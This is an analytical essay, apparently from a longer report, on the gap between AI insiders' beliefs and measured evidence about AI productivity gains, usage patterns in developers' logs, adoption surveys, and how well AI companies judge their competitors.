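The programmers had forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. The machine-learning experts, including staff from frontier developers, had predicted a 38% saving. METR had offered the experts money for accuracy, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for their error.

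The estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The raw averages showed a 34% slowdown, but the jobs randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the programmers' forecasts.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each job would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They could tell long jobs from short ones but were wrong about the difference AI made. Programmers learn how long a job took as soon as it ends, but nobody does the same job both with and without AI, so they can only estimate the saving by comparing a real time with an imagined one.

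Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that work took less effort with AI, which may have made the time feel shorter, but the trial did not test this.

The trial also does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, even in 2025. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the programmers knew them. They expect that AI could save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Sixteen people are also too few to show how large the gap is, among programmers in general, between AI's believed and measured effects on their speed.

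### Doctors and freelancers

There is some similar evidence from medicine. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a study of 252 physicians who used AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The scribes saved some time, and 86.5% of the physicians thought they were spending less time on notes. But those who thought so were no more likely than the others to have saved time.

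People can also underestimate the help they get. Lobentanzer describes an experiment in which freelance programmers all built the same simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The job was short and the same for everyone, the kind of work AI tools of that period did best. Because people err in both directions, dividing every estimate by a fixed number would not correct them.

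### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026, along with its reasons for distrusting them (METR, 2026). The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with a plausible range from 15% less to 9% more. AI may therefore have made no difference to either group.

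Assigning jobs by coin flip removes bias only if people accept either result, and many programmers no longer did. More of them declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back jobs they were unwilling to do without AI. One compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one job had taken.

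Suppose a programmer has ten equally long jobs, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the other six. Using AI would save 20% of the total time. If the programmer keeps two of those four jobs out of the experiment, it will find a saving of only 12.5%.

METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound and believes that AI was saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year before. It bases that belief partly on conversations with the programmers, and its first trial showed that such accounts can be unreliable. The refusals are better evidence than the conversations because the programmers gave up paid work. But they may have refused because AI makes the work more pleasant as well as because it saves time.

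The slowdown measured in 2025 involved models that are now long out of date, so it doesn't show what AI does for programmers today. The lasting finding is the gap between how much programmers believed AI helped them and its measured effect. Nobody knows how wide that gap is now, because no one has managed to repeat the first trial cleanly.

### Asking people directly

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The survey distinguished the speed of people's work from its value. With AI, a researcher might build a data display in an hour instead of a day, but the gain in value is tiny if the display hardly matters to the project.

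The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Two of these questions should have produced matching answers but did not, so the estimates depended partly on the wording.

Respondents also thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial. They may be right, since they did different work from the trial's programmers, but those programmers remembered a gain too, and they were mistaken.

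METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered the survey, so respondents may be unusually keen on AI or unusually interested in the question.

METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or too sceptical. Their work may also suit AI less well, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff are more realistic, which is also the most flattering one. Testing it would require measuring how much AI helps the staff.

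### Anthropic's polls

Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI helps them have risen steeply. In an early company survey, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Anthropic later reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned that figure and suggested that a third party survey employees. By October 2026, staff using the best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

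METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, reached a much smaller figure for the company's progress. It estimates that scores on Anthropic's benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls, which Anthropic ran informally on Slack, as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's gain.

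The twelvefold and 1.9-fold figures measure different things, and both could be roughly right. Someone who does half of a job 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. Staff may have been thinking of the faster half when they answered. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding doesn't increase.

Sceptics of the polls made mistakes too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up its own development.) Anthropic's staff probably greatly overestimated the gain, but they were right that it was large.

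KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration of the company's AI development. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

Company records are an alternative to opinion, but they also need interpreting. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with its conclusion. The 2025 trial is a reason for caution because its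 programmers wrote more code with AI but took longer.

### How OpenAI measures itself

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) relies less on opinion. It estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the jobs its researchers give them. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for jobs that would take four to eight hours.

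The averages don't show the large differences between types of work. The table adds figures from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

| Type of work | Success rate |
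|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

This unevenness may help explain why people misjudge how much AI helps overall. A researcher whose agent watches training runs all night will have a very different impression from a colleague who writes the code that serves customers.

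OpenAI described its method in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judges whether each job succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out the jobs whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, 30 succeed, 35 fail and 35 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 30 out of 65, or 46%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI doesn't say how many jobs it leaves out. It reports that in the first half of 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs.

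Researchers also choose which jobs to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed since March. The success rate could rise without any improvement in the models if researchers have learned what agents do well, and it would understate the improvement if they now hand over harder jobs. METR's second trial had a similar problem when programmers held back jobs.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. These are large sacrifices, but the choices were hypothetical. When METR asked its own respondents how much pay they would give up for a month's access, the median was 29%, and some said they would give up more than their estimated salary.

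Some of OpenAI's evidence doesn't rely on users' estimates. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions. These changes are consistent with the agents' 72% success rate on technical questions. They show only that researchers get help elsewhere, not that they produce better research.

The agents' work appears to have grown much more than the models' rate of improvement. iXBT reports that the agents' working time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with the 14 points a year Epoch AI measured for the field from late 2024. The two indexes use different tests, so even this modest difference is uncertain. Most of the increase in the agents' work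 is also too recent to have affected the models OpenAI has scored.

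## What can a developer see of how AI is used, and what lies outside its records?

A frontier developer's usage logs record the text of its customers' requests, which is evidence about deployment that nobody outside the company has. The logs contain billions of messages and don't depend on anyone's memory. But they cover only that company's customers, and only while those customers are using the product. The developer's staff may know little more than the general public about how everyone else uses AI.

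### How a conversation becomes a statistic

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the fullest public account of the method. It covers use of the chatbot up to July 2025, when 700 million people were sending it 18 billion messages a week.

The researchers randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and took one message from each. With a sample this large, chance alone moves an overall percentage by about a tenth of a point at most. Software then removed names and other identifying details, and no researcher read any of the messages.

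Next, an AI model answered questions about each message. One was whether the message seemed to be part of paid work, with "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. For another, the model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, which the researchers combined into seven groups. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear without the one before it, which might have been for three cultural activities to do with teenagers.

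Researchers then connect messages to jobs through O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task and then to the occupation that usually performs it, which lets the company compare kinds of work. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), conversations about marketing managers' tasks involve about 2.5 times as much text as those about editors' tasks, and marketing managers earn roughly twice as much as editors.

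These labels describe the task, not the user's job. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 43.5% of occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's. For example, a café owner's question about a lease would be labelled as legal work. To learn users' actual jobs, Chatterji and colleagues had a vendor match about 130,000 users to public information about their employment. To protect privacy, the vendor released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

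The last step is to check the model's labels. Chatterji and colleagues compared them with people's labels for a public collection of chats and report that the two agreed closely. But the people were also guessing at the user's purpose, which the researchers acknowledge they never observe directly.

Small labeling errors also matter a lot when measuring uncommon uses. Suppose 4% of messages are about programming, and the model misses one in ten of them and wrongly labels 2% of the others as programming. The measured share will be 5.5%, more than a third too high, and a larger sample won't correct this.

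Similarly, in its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts. Its reports used to rely on a single week, and the March edition covered 5 to 12 February (Anthropic (2026)). Since June it has sampled conversations every day, and the results show why a single week can mislead. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

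### What the logs show

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Chatterji and colleagues | Anthropic's March 2026 index |
| Sample | 1.1 million conversations, one message from each, May 2024 to June 2025 | One million conversations, February 2026 |
| Programming | 4.2% of messages | 35% of use |
| Work | 27% of messages in June 2025 | 45% of conversations in the Claude app |
| Most common uses | Practical guidance, seeking information and writing, together about 77% | Programming |

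The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026). Staff who knew only Claude's logs would think of AI as mainly a programming tool, while staff who knew only ChatGPT's would think of it as a tutor, reference book and editor.

Different definitions explain only some of this gap. Chatterji and colleagues note that an earlier Anthropic study counted only conversations that might involve a job, and found that 33% of these were about programming. In ChatGPT, all technical help, including calculations and data analysis, made up just over 10% of work messages in July 2025, so Claude's share was at least three times as high even among work requests. The researchers think the two products attract different users. The gap has lasted. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that coding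 help made up 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests.

Definitions matter more when comparing one Anthropic report with another. In June the company sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. That last share is about half of February's figure for programming, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the June figures leave out Claude Code and a programmer who asks how a function works probably now counts under explanations.

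A category's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. Daily work messages on ChatGPT rose from 213 million in June 2024 to 716 million a year later, but their share of all messages fell from 47% to 27% because personal messages grew faster.

Even OpenAI's figures for its own product depend on choices that outsiders can't check. The company now publishes a regular series, OpenAI Signals, based on a million messages a month. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compares it with the 2025 study. Both use the same written questions, but information seeking made up 24% of use in mid-2025 according to the study and 18.3% according to Signals. OpenAI has not explained the difference, which is far too large to be chance. Each new version of Signals also revises the figures for earlier months, so an apparent change between two versions may come from the revision.

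### What never reaches the logs

Companies deliberately leave some conversations out of their usage studies. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, users who gave an age under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and closed accounts. They also excluded OpenAI's business and university plans, where much of the paid work probably happens. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers some of this kind of use by classifying conversations with Microsoft's workplace Copilot. Its method allows the label "unclear" for requests that could be either work or personal.

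When usage data leave out a product, a growing use of AI can appear to shrink. Technical help fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to coding agents and to software that calls OpenAI's models directly, neither of which was in their data. Signals also leaves out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic includes traffic from coding agents and from software that calls its models, but only when it comes directly to the company, so it misses customers who use Claude through another firm's cloud service.

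Other kinds of use leave the developer no record. The largest is use of rivals' products. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors in April 2025 as either Claude or Copilot, so Anthropic's logs then covered a small part of the chatbot market. If someone writes code with Claude and plans meals with ChatGPT, neither company has a record of both. People can also download some models and run them on their own computers, as a growing number of American companies do with Chinese models, and the developer has no record of that use.

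Logs also leave out non-users and their reasons for staying away. A developer can see that a customer has stopped using the product, but not whether the customer chose a rival, went back to doing the work by hand or went out of business. Interviews with customers don't necessarily fill this gap. Anthropic's interviews with businesses about adopting AI left out firms that had tried Claude and given up, according to *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* (Cawley, 2026).

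Finally, the record stops when the conversation ends, so a log can show that Claude drafted a contract but not whether a lawyer used it, rewrote it or threw it away. The June report acknowledges that Claude's economic effects will show up in employment and productivity statistics as much as in its logs.

Outside researchers can look past a single company's choices by asking users for their conversations. A second study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) classifies conversations that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated. It uses the companies' own categories, so readers can compare the results directly. The study notes that OpenAI's "seeking information" category covers questions about symptoms, celebrities and the law alike. People who agree to donate may differ from those who don't, though, and probably hold back their most private conversations.

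### A provider with a tenth of the market

Accurate logs from one provider can still give a misleading picture of the whole market. Suppose people have 1,000 conversations with AI, and one provider handles 100 of them. Programming accounts for 60% of that provider's conversations and 10% of the other 900. That makes 60 plus 90, or 150 programming conversations, so the true share is 15%. The provider's figure of 60% is right for its own customers but four times the figure for the whole market.

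The provider has already counted every conversation it has, so it can't improve its estimate without knowing the share among its rivals' customers. If that share were 5%, the true figure would be 10.5%, and if it were 20%, the true figure would be 24%.

The provider can also mistake its own growth for a change in the market. Suppose it wins 100 more conversations from its rivals, 10% of them about programming. Programming now makes up 70 of its 200 conversations, so its share has fallen from 60% to 35%. Programming's share of the whole market is still 15%, but the provider's staff might conclude that people are turning away from programming with AI. Something similar may have happened to Claude. Personal requests rose from 35% to 42% of use in the three months to February 2026, which Anthropic attributes to later adopters bringing more everyday questions than early ones did.

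The answer also depends on what the provider counts. The table keeps the same 1,000 conversations and adds some assumptions about them.

| What is counted | Assumption | Programming's share |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | None | 15% |
| Messages, if people program by chatting | 20 messages in a programming conversation, 5 in any other | 41% |
| Messages, if people program with an agent | 1 message in a programming conversation, 5 in any other | 3% |
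| People | Programmers have 5 conversations each, everyone else has 2 | 7% |
| Working hours | Each programming conversation helps with an hour of work. 340 of the others help with 15 minutes each, and the rest are personal | 64% |

The two rows on messages reflect a real difference between products. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single request from a person. As people hand longer jobs to agents, message counts will understate heavy use. None of the shares in the table is wrong, but a company planning its computing needs, a government planning training courses and an economist studying productivity would each want a different one.

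### Companies, workers and hours

Representative surveys can reach people missing from a developer's logs. Researchers choose or weight the respondents to resemble the whole population. A developer that surveys only its own customers doesn't get such a sample. Of about 9,700 Claude users whom Anthropic surveyed in 2026 and linked to their logs, some 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic had also excluded people who rarely used Claude, and it warns that the survey doesn't represent the general population.

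In late 2025, Anthropic ran its first survey that included people who don't use AI. It obtained answers from 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov and weighted them to match the census. By then, the company had been publishing statistics from its logs for months.

Official and independent surveys measure adoption in several ways.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| US companies that use AI in at least one part of their business | One in five, August 2026 |
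| US employees who use AI at least weekly | 28%, reported in October 2026 |
| US adults who used ChatGPT | 28%, late 2024 |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 1.6% to 6.6%, November 2024 |
| People worldwide who use leading AI systems weekly | At least 700 million, reported in February 2026 |

The company figure comes from *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026). McCrory, who is Anthropic's head of economics, puts the share in the information sector at two in five. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses about AI, and its figure had reached a quarter of companies when *Fortune* reported it in December.

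The figure for employees comes from a two-year study by Gallup and two workforce organisations, described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026). Gallup's own survey for the third quarter of 2026 found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. The share of American employees who use AI at work is therefore about a sixth, more than a quarter or more than half, depending on how often someone must use it to count as a user.

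The working-hours measure, from the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues, combines the share of workers who use AI with the time they spend using it. If 30% of workers use AI for four hours of a 40-hour week, AI helps with 3% of all working hours. This measure comes closer than the others to showing how much work is done with AI, but it relies on workers' memories. A worker who reports using AI for 15 minutes to an hour a day could be at either end, and that alone produces a fourfold range. It is also unclear whether an afternoon in which an agent works alone counts as no assisted hours or several. The measure doesn't show how much time AI saves.

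The median forecast of Murphy and colleagues' panel was 18% by 2030. That would be a ninefold increase from the original estimate of current use, 2%, but a four- to fivefold increase from the revised estimate, 4.1%. Someone who learned the revised figure could reasonably have raised the forecast, or kept it and concluded that adoption would be slower than the panel had thought.

A fifth of companies, more than a quarter of workers and 4% of working hours can all be true figures for AI use, because they measure different things. Suppose an economy has 100 companies and 1,000 workers. Twenty large companies employ 42 people each, and 80 small ones employ two each.

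- Every large company uses AI and no small one does, so 20% of companies use it.
- The large companies employ 840 people. A third of them, or 280, use AI every week, which is 28% of all workers.
- Each of those 280 uses it for six hours of a 40-hour week, which is 1,680 hours out of 40,000, or 4.2%.

In this economy, a survey of companies makes AI look rare, even though 84% of workers have an employer that uses it. In real economies, some people use a personal ChatGPT account at work without their employer's knowledge, so a company may truthfully report no use while half its staff use AI. The surveys also date from different years, and adoption grew between them.

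Surveys have their own errors. Chatterji and colleagues cite research suggesting that people misreport their chatbot use, and people may not realise that a program they use every day contains AI. Logs are less prone to both errors, but adding up companies' logs would not give the number of people who use AI, because the companies count accounts. Someone with two ChatGPT accounts counts twice, and someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude appears in both companies' totals.

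AI use also varies widely between countries. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its worldwide minimum of 700 million weekly users is the same number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT alone seven months earlier, so it probably depends heavily on one developer's logs. Outsiders often can't check insiders' claims about such totals because they are using the insiders' data.

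### Do AI staff know how widely people use AI?

No published study appears to have asked a frontier developer's staff how many people use AI now and checked their answers against a representative survey. The closest is *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares Anthropic's staff with the American public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered the questions in August 2026.

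Anthropic staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten staff expected AI to manage this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. The article argues that if better access to the models explained this difference, the groups should have disagreed about the present as well. This is a fair point against the idea that staff simply know more, but staff who have watched several generations of models improve may know more about how fast AI is progressing than about what it can do now.

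These questions are about what AI can do, and someone can be right about that but wrong about how many people use it. The answers about daily work are more relevant. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both figures are self-reports, which METR's experiments showed to have weaknesses, but they suggest that people at Anthropic experience AI very differently from most other users.

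Anthropic is an unusual workplace in other ways too. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents directed by staff were working six hours for every hour the staff worked themselves. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* adds that employees have bigger budgets for AI tools than most workers and can often try models before release. It quotes McCrory's estimate that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If he is right, an ordinary office in the spring of 2028 will resemble Anthropic in October 2026. Staff who judged current adoption by their own workplace would greatly overestimate it.

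McCrory regards the company's experience as an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, which assumes that other employers will follow the same path later. But a hospital or a building firm has fewer tasks that consist of writing text or code, and it can't reorganise itself around AI as easily as the company that makes the models. Staff who generalise from their own company could therefore misjudge the future as well as the present.

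Comparisons between experts and the public don't settle the matter either. Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center describes a "night and day" gap between the two groups, but the gap is in their hopes and fears about AI. Murphy and colleagues gave their panel a figure for current use before asking for forecasts, so the answers can't show whether the experts already knew it.

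A direct test would take little effort, since Anthropic collected its 1,334 answers in four days. It could ask staff to estimate, without looking anything up, what share of American employees used AI at work in the past week, and compare their answers with Gallup's. The wording would have to match Gallup's closely, because a small change in what counts as use can double the correct answer. Asking the public the same question would show whether staff do any better than people who see AI only in ordinary workplaces.

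## How well do developers know where they stand against competitors?

Developers can judge their rivals' products by buying access and testing them. They know far less about the models, methods and plans that rivals keep secret, and they have both overestimated and underestimated their competitors. In 2023 a Google engineer overestimated the commercial threat from free models, and in January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised much of the American industry. Outsiders have also made large errors about DeepSeek's costs and the amount of computation Anthropic uses.

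### What a company can learn about a rival

| Subject | What a rival can find out | What usually stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Models | How released models perform | Models still in training or in use only by staff |
| Methods | Published papers and downloadable models | How companies train their closed models |
| Money | List prices and the accounts of listed companies | The cost of a training run, discounts to large customers |
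| Plans | Job advertisements, new hires, leaks and legal filings | Release dates and the size of the next model |

Developers can learn the most about competitors' open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run or modify the model. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or a partner, so they see its answers and price but not how the company trained it.

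A company may also find signs in its usage logs that a rival is distilling its model, which means training another model on its outputs. According to a congressional report described in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, federal investigators found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs from American systems. An American company can therefore learn that someone is copying its model, but probably not how much the copying helped.

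Unreleased models make it hard to tell who is ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying in October 2026 that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic could not see which models its rivals had finished but not released.

Suppose company A finishes a model in February and releases it in June, while company B finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in August. In May both companies believe they are ahead, because neither has seen the other's model. By the end of July, A has gone more than five months without seeing a match and may think its lead is at least that long, when it was actually two months.

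Legal filings sometimes give rivals firmer information. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had delayed the first stage of training a new model by more than a month. Amodei later said this stage had moved from November to January. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but accepts that some part of it changed, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

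### The market-entry experiment

Even a company that can see its rivals may fail to consider how good they are. The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) by having groups of students play a market-entry game. In each round, players learned how many places the market had, such as four, and privately chose whether to enter. The best-ranked entrants filled the places and shared $50, with higher ranks getting more. Every other entrant lost $10, and staying out cost nothing.

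If a market has four places and nine people enter, the four winners gain a total of $50 and the five losers lose the same amount, so the group breaks even. Each further entrant costs the group another $10. Some rounds ranked players by chance, and others ranked them by their scores on puzzles or a trivia quiz. Comparing the two kinds of round isolates the effect of people's beliefs about their own skill.

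Camerer and Lovallo told some volunteers, before they signed up, that skill at trivia would affect their winnings. Groups of these volunteers made about $14 a round when chance set the ranks and lost about $13 a round when skill did. The $27 difference is equivalent to nearly three extra entrants per round. Among groups that signed up without being told about the role of skill, the difference was about a third as large.

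The players forecast the number of entrants fairly well, and most people who entered the skill rounds expected the group to lose money but themselves to profit. Camerer and Lovallo called their mistake "reference group neglect". For example, a trivia enthusiast might enter a contest because he thinks he is better than most people at trivia, overlooking that most of the other entrants came because they thought the same.

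Later work limits how far the result extends. Jason Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes an experiment by Moore and colleagues (2007) in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. Grieco and Hogarth suggest that people may enter too often without being overconfident, because they prefer uncertain bets that depend on their own competence. Their experiment supported this explanation, though they also found reference group neglect.

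In AI, the result probably applies best to start-ups that build products on other companies' models, a market that looks easy to enter. Founders who start a company because their team is unusually good at building AI agents will compete with others who started one for the same reason. Training a frontier model looks hard and costs billions of dollars, so Moore's finding gives less reason to expect too many entrants there. There are also few frontier developers, and they hire from one another and test each other's products, whereas the students could not study their opponents.

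A crowded race doesn't prove overconfidence. Suppose six equally good companies each spend $50 billion to compete for a single prize worth $500 billion. Each has a one-in-six chance, worth about $83 billion, so entering is sensible even though five of them will lose. With 12 companies, each chance is worth only about $42 billion, so some of them must overrate their chances or want something besides the money.

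### Google's "no moat" memo

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal document arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an advantage that protects a business from competitors. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the text on 4 May, and Fortune (2023) later identified Sernau as the author. He thought the real threat came from open-source developers, who were making fast progress with little money by improving LLaMA, a Meta model that had leaked earlier that year. He expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model once free ones were about as good.

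The leaked Google memo attracted wide attention. On the day it appeared, Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called it the most interesting writing about language models he had seen in a while. But it was one employee's opinion, and a rival who took it for Google's strategy would have been mistaken. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, introduced the memo with a note that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. According to Techyes, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions, although he hadn't read it in detail.

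Sernau was right that free models would stay close behind and cost far less. So far he has been wrong about the effect on the leading companies, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown fast. His forecast depended on free models becoming about as good as paid ones, but the paid models kept improving. As an insider, he could see how quickly small teams were catching up in the spring of 2023, but he seems to have underestimated how much further Google and its main rival could improve their models.

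### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and anyone could download it. A month earlier, the company had estimated that training V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. On 27 January the chip company Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day fall for any company up to then. Many investors had apparently concluded that advanced AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought.

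Investors misread DeepSeek's reported training cost, which covered only the computing time for the final run and left out earlier research, failed experiments, staff and chip purchases. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that month, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, far less than many people assumed. He judged that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the industry's usual yearly decline in costs.

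Amodei knew Anthropic's own costs, so he had a better basis for comparison than investors did. He also had a motive to play down DeepSeek's achievement, because DeepSeek competed with Anthropic and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Later events mostly support him, since demand for chips kept growing and Chinese models stayed behind the leading American ones.

American developers also underestimated how soon a Chinese company could release a competitive reasoning model. Sam Altman called DeepSeek's R1 impressive, particularly for its price, and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. He told Reddit users that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years. These remarks are incomplete evidence, because an executive may have privately expected a strong competitor, but changing a release schedule suggests that R1 did surprise OpenAI.

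Lawmakers heard a simplified version of the rivals' comparisons. At a House hearing in April 2025, the chairman, Jay Obernolte, said that a new Google model achieved 98% of R1's performance for 3% of the cost (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, in *Transcript*). The 98% appears to come from dividing one model's rating by the other's on a site where users vote for the better of two answers. These ratings have no natural zero, so a ratio between them means little. The 3% seems to compare the number of chips needed to run each model, which leaves out the cost of training.

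The House Select Committee on China, which has the power to investigate, could not settle the facts either. In April 2025 it concluded that DeepSeek was "highly likely" to have used unlawful techniques to copy American models, and said that DeepSeek "appears to be" running on restricted Nvidia chips (PYMNTS, *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*). Nvidia replied that it followed the government's export rules exactly.

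### Chinese models inside American companies

By 2026 American businesses were widely using Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) summarises the evidence from a report on this, which the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, processed 60% of American tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process.) American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token.

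OpenRouter's figure could be too low or too high. The House report warns that it may greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because it misses companies that run them on their own machines. But it may also overstate the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to switch between models and care about price, and it misses customers, such as banks, that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

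Market share also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or money. If open-weight models handle 60% of tokens at a thirtieth of other models' price, they account for only about 5% of spending. At a fifth of the price, they account for about 23%. An American developer who tracks revenue could therefore think that Chinese models hardly matter, while an engineer who tracks tokens could think that they have already won.

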